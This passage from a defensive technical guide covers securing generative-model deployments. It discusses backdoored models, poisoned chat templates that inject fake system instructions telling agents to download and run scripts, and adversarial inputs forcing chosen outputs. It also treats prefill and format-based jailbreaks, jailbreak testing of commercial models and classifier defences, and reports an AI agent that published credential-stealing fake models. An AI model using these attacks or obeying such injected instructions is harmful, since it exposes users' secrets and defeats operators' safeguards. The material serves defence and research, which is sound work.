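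The next step is to inspect the template, which for the picture firm mostly concerns the captioning side of its model. Reading the template isn't very reliable, because the attack by Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds. Comparing it with the maker's original works better, since every difference should have an explanation. In April 2026 the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face shared only 3,130 distinct templates, which makes the comparison easier and means an unfamiliar template deserves attention. The firm can also keep its own reviewed template and set the serving software to use it instead of the one in the file. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar looks for the unread bytes without running anything and rebuilds the file with the same weights but without the extra data. None of these measures helps if the maker's original template is malicious.

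The operator should load the model only at this point, and on an isolated machine that holds no secrets, because a malicious model may steal them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software security company JFrog into a case from 24 November. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model that collected passwords and access keys from the settings of the server it ran on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and sent out the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake with no weights in it. JFrog found no sign that either model had stolen from anyone else, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

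The code uploaded what it stole to Hugging Face itself, as a new file in the attacker's repository, so a firewall that allows all traffic to the hub would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup advises operators to allow downloads from the hub and block uploads. Copying the files onto the test machine and then disconnecting it from the network is safer still. A container, the usual lightweight way to separate programs on one server, may not be enough. The attacker in the Qwen2 campaign later published a script that could break out of a container and take over the host, so a separate virtual machine is a better choice.

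The firm should monitor what the computer does while the model loads. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, records each request a model makes to the operating system and looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending data out. It took 12.3 seconds for a typical model. Of their first 41 malicious models, 19 acted only when somebody ran them, so the test also has to run the model on a few pictures and prompts. On the set of 84 malicious files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful during the test (16 only printed text), and others needed Windows or software that wasn't installed. ModelShield would also miss a payload that waits for a certain date or input.

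Some fakes can be detected just by checking the file size. One model that Ali and Case caught was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The fake gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine and was downloaded 108 times in three days.

The firm should then test the model's behaviour by running the maker's published benchmarks, its own refusal tests and a few hundred ordinary requests, and comparing the results with the maker's. This catches a damaged or swapped model and any tampering that shows in everyday use, but not harmful behaviour set off by a trigger the testers never type.

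Finally, to promote the model to production, the firm copies the exact files it tested into private storage, records their hashes and the approver's name, and sets its public servers to load only from there. A later change on the hub then can't reach customers by itself. Every new version goes through the whole procedure again, even one described as fixing a single wrong setting.

### Generators with a hidden trigger

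A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, so its owner can test it for months and see nothing wrong. This differs from an attack on an unaltered model, where the attacker searches for an unusual input that forces the model to produce a chosen output.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn of IBM Research showed in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) how to do this to a picture generator. The attacker picks a trigger vector z\* and a target picture x\*, then trains an altered generator G\* to keep the following sum small:

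average distance between G\*(z) and G(z) + λ × distance between G\*(z\*) and x\*

The first term, an average over ordinary latent vectors z, keeps the altered generator close to the original G. The second term trains it to produce the attacker's target, and λ sets the balance between the two. Random testing is extremely unlikely to find the trigger. For example, if the generator takes 100 numbers between −1 and 1, the trigger might work whenever every number is within 0.1 of the attacker's choice. Each random number has about a one in ten chance of falling in that range, so a random vector sets off the backdoor with probability 10^−100. But the attacker can't use the trigger if the server draws the vectors itself and never accepts one from a user. The attack is now mostly of historical interest because GANs have lost ground to diffusion models.

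An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its training data, without touching the finished model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model had learned from some twenty times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and it's unclear whether subtler behaviour is as easy to plant. But training data comes largely from the open web, so an honest maker could publish a backdoored model without knowing it, and checking the publisher would not reveal the backdoor.

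Altering a template takes even less effort, because the attacker trains nothing. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and more than 80% of attempts to make them include a web address chosen by the attacker succeeded. The researchers measured no loss of quality without the trigger. *BadTemplate* (2026), from the same month, applies the idea to models that sort text into categories. The attack works because models are trained to follow instructions in the system prompt, so a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse this way.

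By November attackers were using the method. Three of the five models that Düzgün found had a template that reacted to the words "What is" by adding a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Any tester would have typed those words within minutes, but might have noticed little in a chat window with no tools attached. A firm that logs the full text its model receives, rather than just the user's message, would see the added instruction.

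Backdoors are easier to detect in a template than in the weights. Templates are readable text, and Malspark parsed 572,184 of them without running a model. A backdoor in the weights is a slight change spread over billions of numbers, and the malware scanners don't check for it. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight language models that tries to reconstruct the trigger, using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and a clean result doesn't prove that a model is clean, which is a further reason to keep tools and secrets away from the captioning model. If the firm also screens the captions, the worst a hidden trigger can do is probably to produce a bad caption.

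### What the hub checks and removes

Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses and for pickles that call suspicious functions, and it shows results from outside security companies. Scanners that look for forbidden functions miss functions that aren't on their list and archives they can't open. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered* describes two malicious models that passed the checks because they were compressed in an unusual way, so that one scanner apparently didn't recognise a pickle. Such scanners also flag harmless files that use forbidden functions. Ali and Case ran four of them on a sample of 10,000 models. Together the scanners raised 565 alarms, of which only 8 were real. ModelShield caught 5 of those 8.

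The four scanners each found between 29% and 93% of the 41 models that ModelShield had flagged. This comparison is biased in ModelShield's favor because the set contains only models it had already caught. Combining both kinds of scanner is the sensible choice, and Ali and Case also recommend it.

Scanning works less well against the newer routes. The hub's scans missed both Fogel and colleagues' templates and the Qwen2 miner. They missed the miner because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was ordinary Python code. The firm shouldn't take the absence of a warning as proof that a model is safe.

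Moderators act quickly once somebody reports a model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the JFrog case on the day they appeared. But new accounts are free, and the Qwen2 attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. The volume of malicious uploads is also large. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces, small applications hosted by Hugging Face, that promoted fake game cheats. An intruder also broke into Hugging Face's own internal systems in July 2026, although the company told Axios, in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

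Moderators also have to decide whether to allow models that do what their descriptions say. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is open to interpretation whether a model with its refusals removed was designed for those purposes.

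Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argues that a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, but sharing the modified model on a hub makes it available to everyone. The underlying models are also capable. In September, Anthropic found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, replies that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make the technique possible, says he feels torn.

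In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same author with milder names, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The firm can't rely on the hub to decide which models are acceptable. If it serves such a model to the public, it must rely entirely on its own screening to refuse harmful requests. An "uncensored" label is also a reason to check a model more carefully before loading it, because all five of the malicious models that Düzgün found were advertised that way.

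## Inputs that force a generator to produce a chosen output

A picture generator with clean files and no hidden trigger can still produce a picture its operator never wanted. The output depends only on the weights and the input, so an attacker who has a copy of the weights can start from a chosen picture and work back to an input that produces it. If the service accepts that input, the operator's server generates the picture and returns it as the model's output.

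*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes an early version of this attack. The targets are autoencoders, which pair an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers with a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the list. In the paper's scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the numbers. An attacker posts a picture of a kitten with alterations too slight to notice. The sender compresses it, and the receiver's decoder turns the numbers into a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

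Kos and colleagues computed the alterations in three ways: by fooling a classifier they had attached to the encoder's compressed representation, by pushing the decoder's output towards a target picture, and by pushing the compressed representation towards that of the target. In all three, the attacker had to work through the encoder, and the researchers assumed that the model could already reconstruct pictures like the target.

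Two years later, Pasquini and colleagues described an attack without either restriction. The attacker supplies the latent vector directly, because a GAN has no encoder, and can choose a target the generator never learned to produce.

### Computing the latent vector

An out-domain example must have a negligible chance of belonging to the kind of data the generator was trained on. A picture of a shoe would qualify for a generator trained on faces. The latent vector that produces the picture must also look like an ordinary random one, so that the operator has no reason to reject the input.

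The attacker chooses a target picture x and searches for the vector z that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(x, z) = d(x, G(z)) + ρ(z)

The term d(x, G(z)) is the distance between the target x and the image the generator produces from z. Pasquini and colleagues measured it mainly by mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The other term, ρ(z), is a penalty that grows as the vector z looks less random.

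The penalty compares moments. The i-th moment of a list of numbers is the average of their i-th powers, so the first moment is the ordinary mean and the second is the average square. Numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 should have first, second, third and fourth moments of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The penalty adds up the squared shortfalls:

ρ(z) = ω₁(μ₁ − m₁)² + ω₂(μ₂ − m₂)² + … + ω_k(μ_k − m_k)²

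Here μᵢ is the moment that truly random numbers should have, mᵢ is the moment of the numbers in the attacker's vector, and ωᵢ is a weight. For example, if the average square of the numbers is 1.5 when it should be 1, the penalty rises by 0.25 × ω₂. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for the bell curve and six for numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the moments should be 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and 1/7. For distributions like these, the complete list of moments identifies the distribution, so a vector that matches the first few is hard to distinguish from a random one.

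The search uses gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. The attacker begins with a random vector. From the weights, software calculates how much a small increase in each number of z would raise or lower L. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The attacker then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers L,

new z = z − η × ∇L(x, z),

where η is the step size, and repeats until the picture stops improving. For the even distribution, any number that strays outside the range goes back to the nearest limit. The generator's weights never change, and the service sees only the finished vector.

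### Why a test of the input fails

Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the operator tests each vector before generating any output. The service rejects a vector if fewer than 5% of truly random vectors would look at least as odd. They tried three standard tests, which all led to the same decisions, and reported results for the Anderson–Darling test. This test sorts the vector's numbers and compares the share below each value with the share expected from a random draw, giving extra weight to the extremes.

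Between 99% and 100% of the forged vectors passed the test. At this threshold, the test rejects 5% of truly random vectors by design, so the forged vectors passed more often than random ones would. A stricter test would mostly hurt honest users. An operator could instead reject vectors that fit suspiciously well, but an attacker who knew this could loosen the penalty until the fit looked ordinary.

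The test fails because it ignores the order of the numbers in the vector. One hundred different numbers can be arranged in about 10^158 orders. Every order gets the same test result, but the generator will usually produce a different picture from each. Matching four moments therefore restricts the attacker very little. A more elaborate test could look for patterns in the order, but the attacker could add a matching term to ρ. The operator cannot determine what the picture shows by testing the numbers alone.

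### What the experiments found

Pasquini and colleagues trained generators of two designs, DCGAN and ACGAN. DCGAN is a standard early GAN for pictures, and ACGAN also takes a class label, such as "ship". They used training pictures from CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (street photographs of house numbers) and ColorMNIST (handwritten digits on backgrounds of a random colour). They trained one generator for each combination of design, training set, latent length and type of random number.

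They then tried to force each generator to produce 128 target pictures, 32 from each of four other collections: handwritten characters, celebrities' faces, shoes, and everyday objects from classes that do not appear in CIFAR10. Every picture was 32 by 32 pixels.

The errors are easier to picture as brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A mean squared error of 0.003693, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, becomes √0.003693 × 255, or about 15 levels. An error of 0.0106 is about 26 levels, and 0.0437 is about 53. With bell-curve vectors, the results were as follows:

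| Generator and training pictures | 100 numbers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR10 | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| DCGAN, SVHN | 35 | 27 | 25 |
| DCGAN, ColorMNIST | 64 | 59 | 53 |
| ACGAN, CIFAR10 | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| ACGAN, SVHN | 42 | 33 | 33 |

Longer vectors gave better copies. A colour picture of this size has 3,072 pixel values, so a vector of 100 numbers has one number for about every 31 pixel values, while a vector of 512 has one for every 6. The type of random number made no important difference.

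Disguising the vector increased the attacker's error only a little. Without the penalty that disguises it, the error for the DCGANs trained on CIFAR10 fell by about two levels, from 15 to 13 for the longest vectors and from 26 to 24 for the shortest. For the house-number generators, it fell by six to eight levels.

Class labels did not prevent the attack either. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the operator picks the class and the attacker cannot change it, and still found a vector for every target in every class. But the attacker has to know the class before the search. An operator could probably stop most attempts by picking the class at random after receiving the vector, although with ten classes an attacker would guess correctly one time in ten.

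The attack failed on ColorMNIST: the pictures it produced did not resemble their targets. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the training pictures. A generator trained only on digits against plain backgrounds has few shapes and textures to combine into a face or a shoe. They estimated variety by Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, and found that the error fell as entropy rose. This explanation is plausible, but they compared only three training sets.

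They also found that a family of GANs built from ResNet blocks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, resisted the attack even after training on CIFAR10. They suspected the architecture was the reason but gave no figures. The resistance shows only that one search method did poorly, so an operator should not count it as a defence.

A public generator of celebrity faces produced handwritten digits when given certain input vectors. When Pasquini and colleagues moved gradually from the vector for an ordinary face to the vector for a digit, the black of the hair and the shine on the forehead deformed into the digit. The generator apparently formed the digit from parts of faces.

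Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) surveyed attacks on GANs and autoencoders in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* and found that defences were still rare.

### When a forced picture does harm

The attacker must already have the complete target image to run the search, so the attack gives them no new information or content. This makes it very different from a jailbreak that gets a model to write instructions the user did not know.

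The harm comes from the picture appearing under the website's own name. Pasquini and colleagues compare the attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's code to other people as though it were part of the site. In the stored form, the site saves the code and serves it to everyone who opens the page. A site that saves and displays the pictures its users generate could serve a pornographic or racist picture in the same way. But an ordinary picture runs no code and can't steal a visitor's password, so the result is closer to defacement, the vandalism of a site's visible content.

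For the firm that draws pictures from prompts, the danger depends on what happens to a finished picture. If the firm shows recent pictures in a public gallery, or gives each one a web address that anyone can open, other people can see the attacker's picture and blame the firm. A picture that only the attacker can see does little harm. Faking a screenshot would be easier than forcing the generator to produce the picture, although the firm would find it harder to deny a picture that is really on its server. But some pictures are illegal to possess, and even a private copy of one in the firm's storage is a problem.

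The attack matters more if the firm attaches a signed label to each picture stating that its model made it. On a forced picture, the label would be true but very misleading. Someone who wanted to embarrass the firm could publish the labeled picture as proof of what the model draws without being forced.

This attack poses less risk to a site that already hosts photographs uploaded by users, because an attacker can simply upload the picture. The site is still exposed if it screens uploads but not generated pictures, on the assumption that those are safe. The 2019 experiments show that this assumption is wrong even for a generator trained only on cartoon faces.

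### Starting noise and starting images

An attacker who can choose a diffusion model's starting noise has much the same power as one who can choose a GAN's latent vector. Researchers have studied this mostly to test concept erasure, which means editing a trained model so that it no longer generates certain content, such as nudity or a living artist's style.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each edited by one of nine methods to forget one of six concepts, such as nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches. For each picture of a forgotten concept, they ran the generation process backwards to find starting noise (inversion), then ran it forwards again. The edited models reproduced the pictures with an average error of about 14 brightness levels or less.

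The noise was also plausible. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far its probability was from that of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for noise computed from ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 would mean that the noise for the forgotten pictures was as close to random as the noise for ordinary ones. The highest ratio they found was 2.49, and even then the two groups overlapped. They could also find at least ten clearly different noise vectors for the same picture, so a list of banned vectors would be useless. They needed the model's weights to do all of this.

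The attacker may not need the exact weights to compute useful noise. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests edited models with noise computed on the edited model itself and with noise computed on a substitute that has the same architecture. The firm should therefore not assume that adding a private adapter to a public model will prevent this attack.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason to expect such noise to exist. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that leads to it. They consider a layer of the form

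g(x) = f(N(x)) + x,

where N is a normalisation step that keeps its result within fixed bounds and f is any continuous function. Because the result of N is bounded, f can shift x by at most some distance M. To get a chosen output y, the attacker needs an x for which

x = y − f(N(x)).

The right-hand side always lies within distance M of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the input the attacker wants.

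Each step of a typical deterministic diffusion process has this form, so the whole chain of steps is also surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced from some starting noise. This is true whatever the model learned, so safety training can't prevent it. But the proof doesn't show how to find the right noise, which might be so unusual that a simple input test would catch it. The proof also doesn't cover processes that add fresh randomness along the way, or attacks that use only a prompt.

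A forced picture is also poor evidence of what a model has learned. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that an unconstrained search could make even a model with random weights draw a recognisable target. For a fairer test, it penalised any path from noise to picture on which the average square of the numbers fell far below its normal level. This penalty, meant to rule out false positives, resembles the second-moment part of ρ that the 2019 attack used to deceive an operator. Twelve erasure methods still failed the stricter test, even without a prompt.

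Someone may accuse an operator's model of having memorised a copyrighted photograph and present an exact copy that the model generated. The copy is strong evidence if the accuser typed an ordinary prompt, but it may be no evidence about the training data if they supplied the noise that the model starts from. To tell which happened, the operator needs a record of every input, including settings that most users never change.

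Most attackers would not bother to compute noise if the service accepts a starting image. The software mixes the user's image with noise, and the model cleans up the result, guided by a prompt. A strength setting controls how much noise is added. Roboflow's *Stability AI Image Generation* explains that in Stability AI's service a strength of 0 "would yield an image that is identical to the input". A user who can choose a strength of 0 can upload any picture and get it back as a generated one, without access to the model's weights or any mathematics.

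The setting that controls how closely the output resembles the uploaded picture can run in opposite directions on different services. Cloudflare's *stable diffusion v1 5 img2img* describes lower values as keeping the output closer to the upload, while in AWS's *Diffusion 1.0 image to image*, values close to 1 give pictures very similar to the source. An operator who switches suppliers but keeps the old limit could allow the outputs that limit was meant to block.

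### Forced text

A user can often make a language model produce a known text by asking it to repeat the text, though the model may refuse. Researchers have also found a counterpart to the latent vector. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to compute one such list directly instead of starting from a token, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A single list made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

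For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The model can guess much of an ordinary sentence from the words before it, but with random words the computed list has to supply everything. As with GANs, capacity varied with the model, and the limit for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller relative, was 512 tokens of ordinary text. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) later showed that an unchanged model can produce several chosen tokens in a single pass rather than one by one.

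Jiang and Haghtalab used computed lists of numbers as input to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. They stress that their proof applies to this kind of input and does not extend to ordinary prompts made of tokens. A service that accepts only text therefore blocks this method.

Letting users force just the beginning of a reply is a more serious problem than letting them force a whole picture, because the attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the output in advance. Safety training often works by making a refusal likely at the start of the reply. If the user writes that start, known as a prefill, the model may continue from it and supply information the user didn't have.

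In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 plainly harmful requests. They prepared 23 kinds of opening for the model's answer, with five versions of each. An attacker who could try all 115 succeeded on nearly every request with most of the models, and larger models were generally no safer. The best single kind of opening was less effective, but still worked on 74% to over 90% of requests for most of the large recent models. An attack counted as successful only if two other language models both judged the answer harmful.

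Some providers used to offer prefills as a convenience. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, still online in July 2025, recommended them for skipping preambles and keeping to a format. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models return an error when a request includes a prefill.

Customers can also alter what the model supposedly said earlier in a conversation, because many APIs rely on the customer's software to send the whole history with each new message. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a partial check in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the next message. If anything before a block has changed, including the system prompt or the list of tools, the request fails. However, Anthropic lets customers drop the affected blocks so that the request succeeds, which means the check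 protects the reasoning more than the rest of the history.

Users can also control a model's output by specifying its format. Many services let a customer require, for example, a list of fields in a fixed order. At each step, the serving software removes every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) points out that this changes the set of possible outputs without changing the prompt or the weights. A format that excludes refusals therefore prevents the model from refusing. The format is also untrusted text, and *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) warns that prompt screening may never examine it.

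### What to accept from users

The firm's safest choice is to sample all latent vectors and starting noise on its own server and never accept them from outside. This blocks both the 2019 attack and hidden triggers in a GAN, but only if the server's software has not been tampered with. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes a compromised random number generator that determines the image in advance.

Some products, such as a site with sliders for age and hair colour, need to let users influence the latent vector. The server can convert the slider positions into a vector itself. With ten sliders, the user controls ten numbers instead of all 512 in the vector, and the operator sets the limits on those ten.

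Many customers want to be able to repeat a picture, and they can do so with a seed, a whole number from which the software computes the noise. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) explains that the seed only selects a reproducible list of noise vectors and has no direct role in drawing the picture. The seed setting in AWS's *Stability AI Image Services* runs from 0 to 4,294,967,294. Because the noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, an attacker has practically no chance of finding one among these roughly 4.3 billion seeds that matches noise computed to force a chosen output.

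Letting users choose the seed still gives an attacker some control over the output. Suppose an innocent prompt produces an obscene picture for one seed in a million. An attacker with a copy of the firm's model can try seeds at home and, at one picture a second, will find such a seed in about twelve days on average. The attacker then sends the firm a single request with that prompt and seed. If the server picks the seed, the attacker has to send about a million requests instead, which the firm would notice.

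The firm can have both repeatability and control by choosing the seed itself, storing it, and giving the customer a reference number. This also keeps the seed private, which matters to customers who sell their prompts, because a known seed makes the prompt easier to reconstruct. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty et al., 2025) found that several popular image tools used at most 2^32 different seeds. The researchers tried every seed on 50 published pictures whose noise came from such a tool and found the right one each time, in about 140 minutes per picture.

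Mächtle and colleagues recommend a cryptographic random number generator with 256-bit seeds. Drawing the noise this way takes about eight times as long, but that step accounts for at most 0.037% of the total time to generate an image. The longer seed doesn't make it easier to force a chosen output, since finding a seed that produces the desired noise is infeasible.

Starting images need different treatment because users have good reasons to send them. The firm should screen each upload as it would any other photograph, and its server should enforce a minimum amount of change regardless of what the web page allows. This prevents exact copies but not close ones, so the firm should treat the result as partly the user's picture and not label it as purely the model's work.

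For text, the firm's server can store each conversation and accept only the user's new message. This blocks partial replies and invented history without the firm having to detect them. Business customers who need structured output can choose from formats written by the firm, each of which lets the model refuse. If they must supply their own format, the firm should screen it together with the prompt.

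A firm can easily undermine these rules by accident, because serving software often accepts many more settings than a web page displays, and an attacker can send requests without using the page. The firm's gateway should pass on only settings that are on a short approved list and have values within their limits, and refuse everything else. The firm should review the settings again after every software update, because a new version may add more.

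Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger defender could check the finished picture as well as the input. This is fairly easy for a generator with a narrow subject. A site that draws only faces can refuse any picture in which a face detector finds no face. This would catch a shoe or a swastika, but not an offensive picture of a face. A general image generator has no single subject to check for, so the firm needs classifiers that look for forbidden content.

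Finally, the firm should not publish pictures automatically. It can keep each new picture visible only to the account that requested it until the user asks to share it, and then run a further check. A person should review pictures before they appear in a front-page gallery, because a gallery there gives an attacker the largest audience. The firm should also record which account made each picture and where every copy is stored, including thumbnails and previews, so that staff can quickly remove all copies of a picture that gets past the checks.

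## Screening requests and outputs, and testing the screen

Most people who want a forbidden picture will type a request for it, so the firm's main protection is software that screens requests and outputs. This software needs a written list of what the firm forbids. Anthropic published such a list for Claude Fable 5, setting out which cybersecurity harms the model's classifiers should and should not block.

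### What each layer sees

The model itself is the first layer of screening, because developers train language models to refuse certain requests. These refusals add nothing to the operator's costs and can take the whole prompt into account, but training doesn't guarantee them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, and the model blocked only 14% of them on its own. That model is long out of date, but many open-weight models are still easy to jailbreak. A plain diffusion model can't refuse requests at all, and editing unwanted concepts out of its weights is unreliable.

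A prompt classifier runs before the model, so a blocked request uses only the compute needed for the check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that filters consider the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. On a picture service, the classifier also has to assess any uploaded image together with the text. A photograph of a stranger is harmless, as are most instructions about clothing, but together they may be a request to undress someone, as in the Grok chatbot scandal of early 2026. The classifier's weakness is that it has to predict the model's output, and the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture with one seed and an obscene one with another.

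An output classifier checks what the user would receive. With text, it can run while the model is writing and stop the reply partway. With pictures, it can only run near the end, because the early passes of a diffusion model contain mostly noise, so the firm uses the computing time for a whole picture before rejecting it. The classifier also checks only the output, so it can miss harms that depend on other facts. For example, a convincing portrait may be defamatory only if it shows a real person.

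Services detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that barely change when someone resizes a picture, with a shared list. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains that historically a limited stock of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, circulated repeatedly. A generator makes new images that match nothing on the list, so the firm can use hashes to screen uploads but needs a classifier for the images its model generates.

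The last layer is a review of each account over time. Lee argues that a single request carries almost no information, because a prompt that trips a filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing mistake or someone's first attempt at a jailbreak. A whole session shows more, such as a growing number of refusals or requests at suspiciously regular intervals. The review takes little computing time but requires the firm to keep records of what customers do. It also acts late, when some harmful outputs may already have gone out, and a banned user can open another account. Identifying the type of abuse is harder than detecting it. In Lee's simulation, the best method for sorting sessions into nine categories scored 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

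### Why jailbreaks persist

A jailbreak puts a forbidden request into a form that the model's training, or the screen's, did not cover. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that combine in more than 100 million ways, too many for any developer to train on. Refusing every request that looks slightly suspicious would also turn away paying customers such as chemistry students and security engineers.

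The effort a developer puts into defences still makes a large difference. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading commercial models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests concerned cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as explosives. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. These costs are for an attacker who already has the team's software. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

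A model can pass that test and still give harmful answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covered a wider range of harms and got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges. Its successor, Fable 5.1, gave 1,282 in a test with half as many families of attack. On the attacks used against both versions, Fable 5.1 lost most of Fable 5's improvement over an earlier model. Even a minor update therefore has to go through the refusal tests again.

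### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built their classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that name permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every permitted and forbidden category. Software then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on the results, along with a large amount of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When the policy changes, the operator edits the rules and generates new examples.

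One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. The second produces a score after every token. After t tokens it estimates

p(the complete reply is harmful | its first t tokens),

and the service stops the reply when this estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming. It invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One seemed to at first, but the researchers found that a flaw in the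 service had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. Tests therefore have to cover the finished service as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version blocked 95% of the artificial jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype and never attacked the improved version, though the two sets of figures are often quoted together. The improved version also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

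The absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring for a picture service than for a chatbot. An attacker who uses a chatbot to help make a weapon needs answers for many steps. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a single forbidden picture is harmful by itself, so the firm has to count individual failures.

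A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's successor system. The researchers first attacked the old design again. In 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours each to find. The old design judged the prompt and the reply separately, so it could miss a reply that looked harmless on its own but not alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

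They recovered the cost by screening in two stages. A cheap check looks at everything and passes doubtful cases to an expensive one. Because the first stage refuses nobody, it can afford many false alarms. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing:

score = σ(w · a + b)

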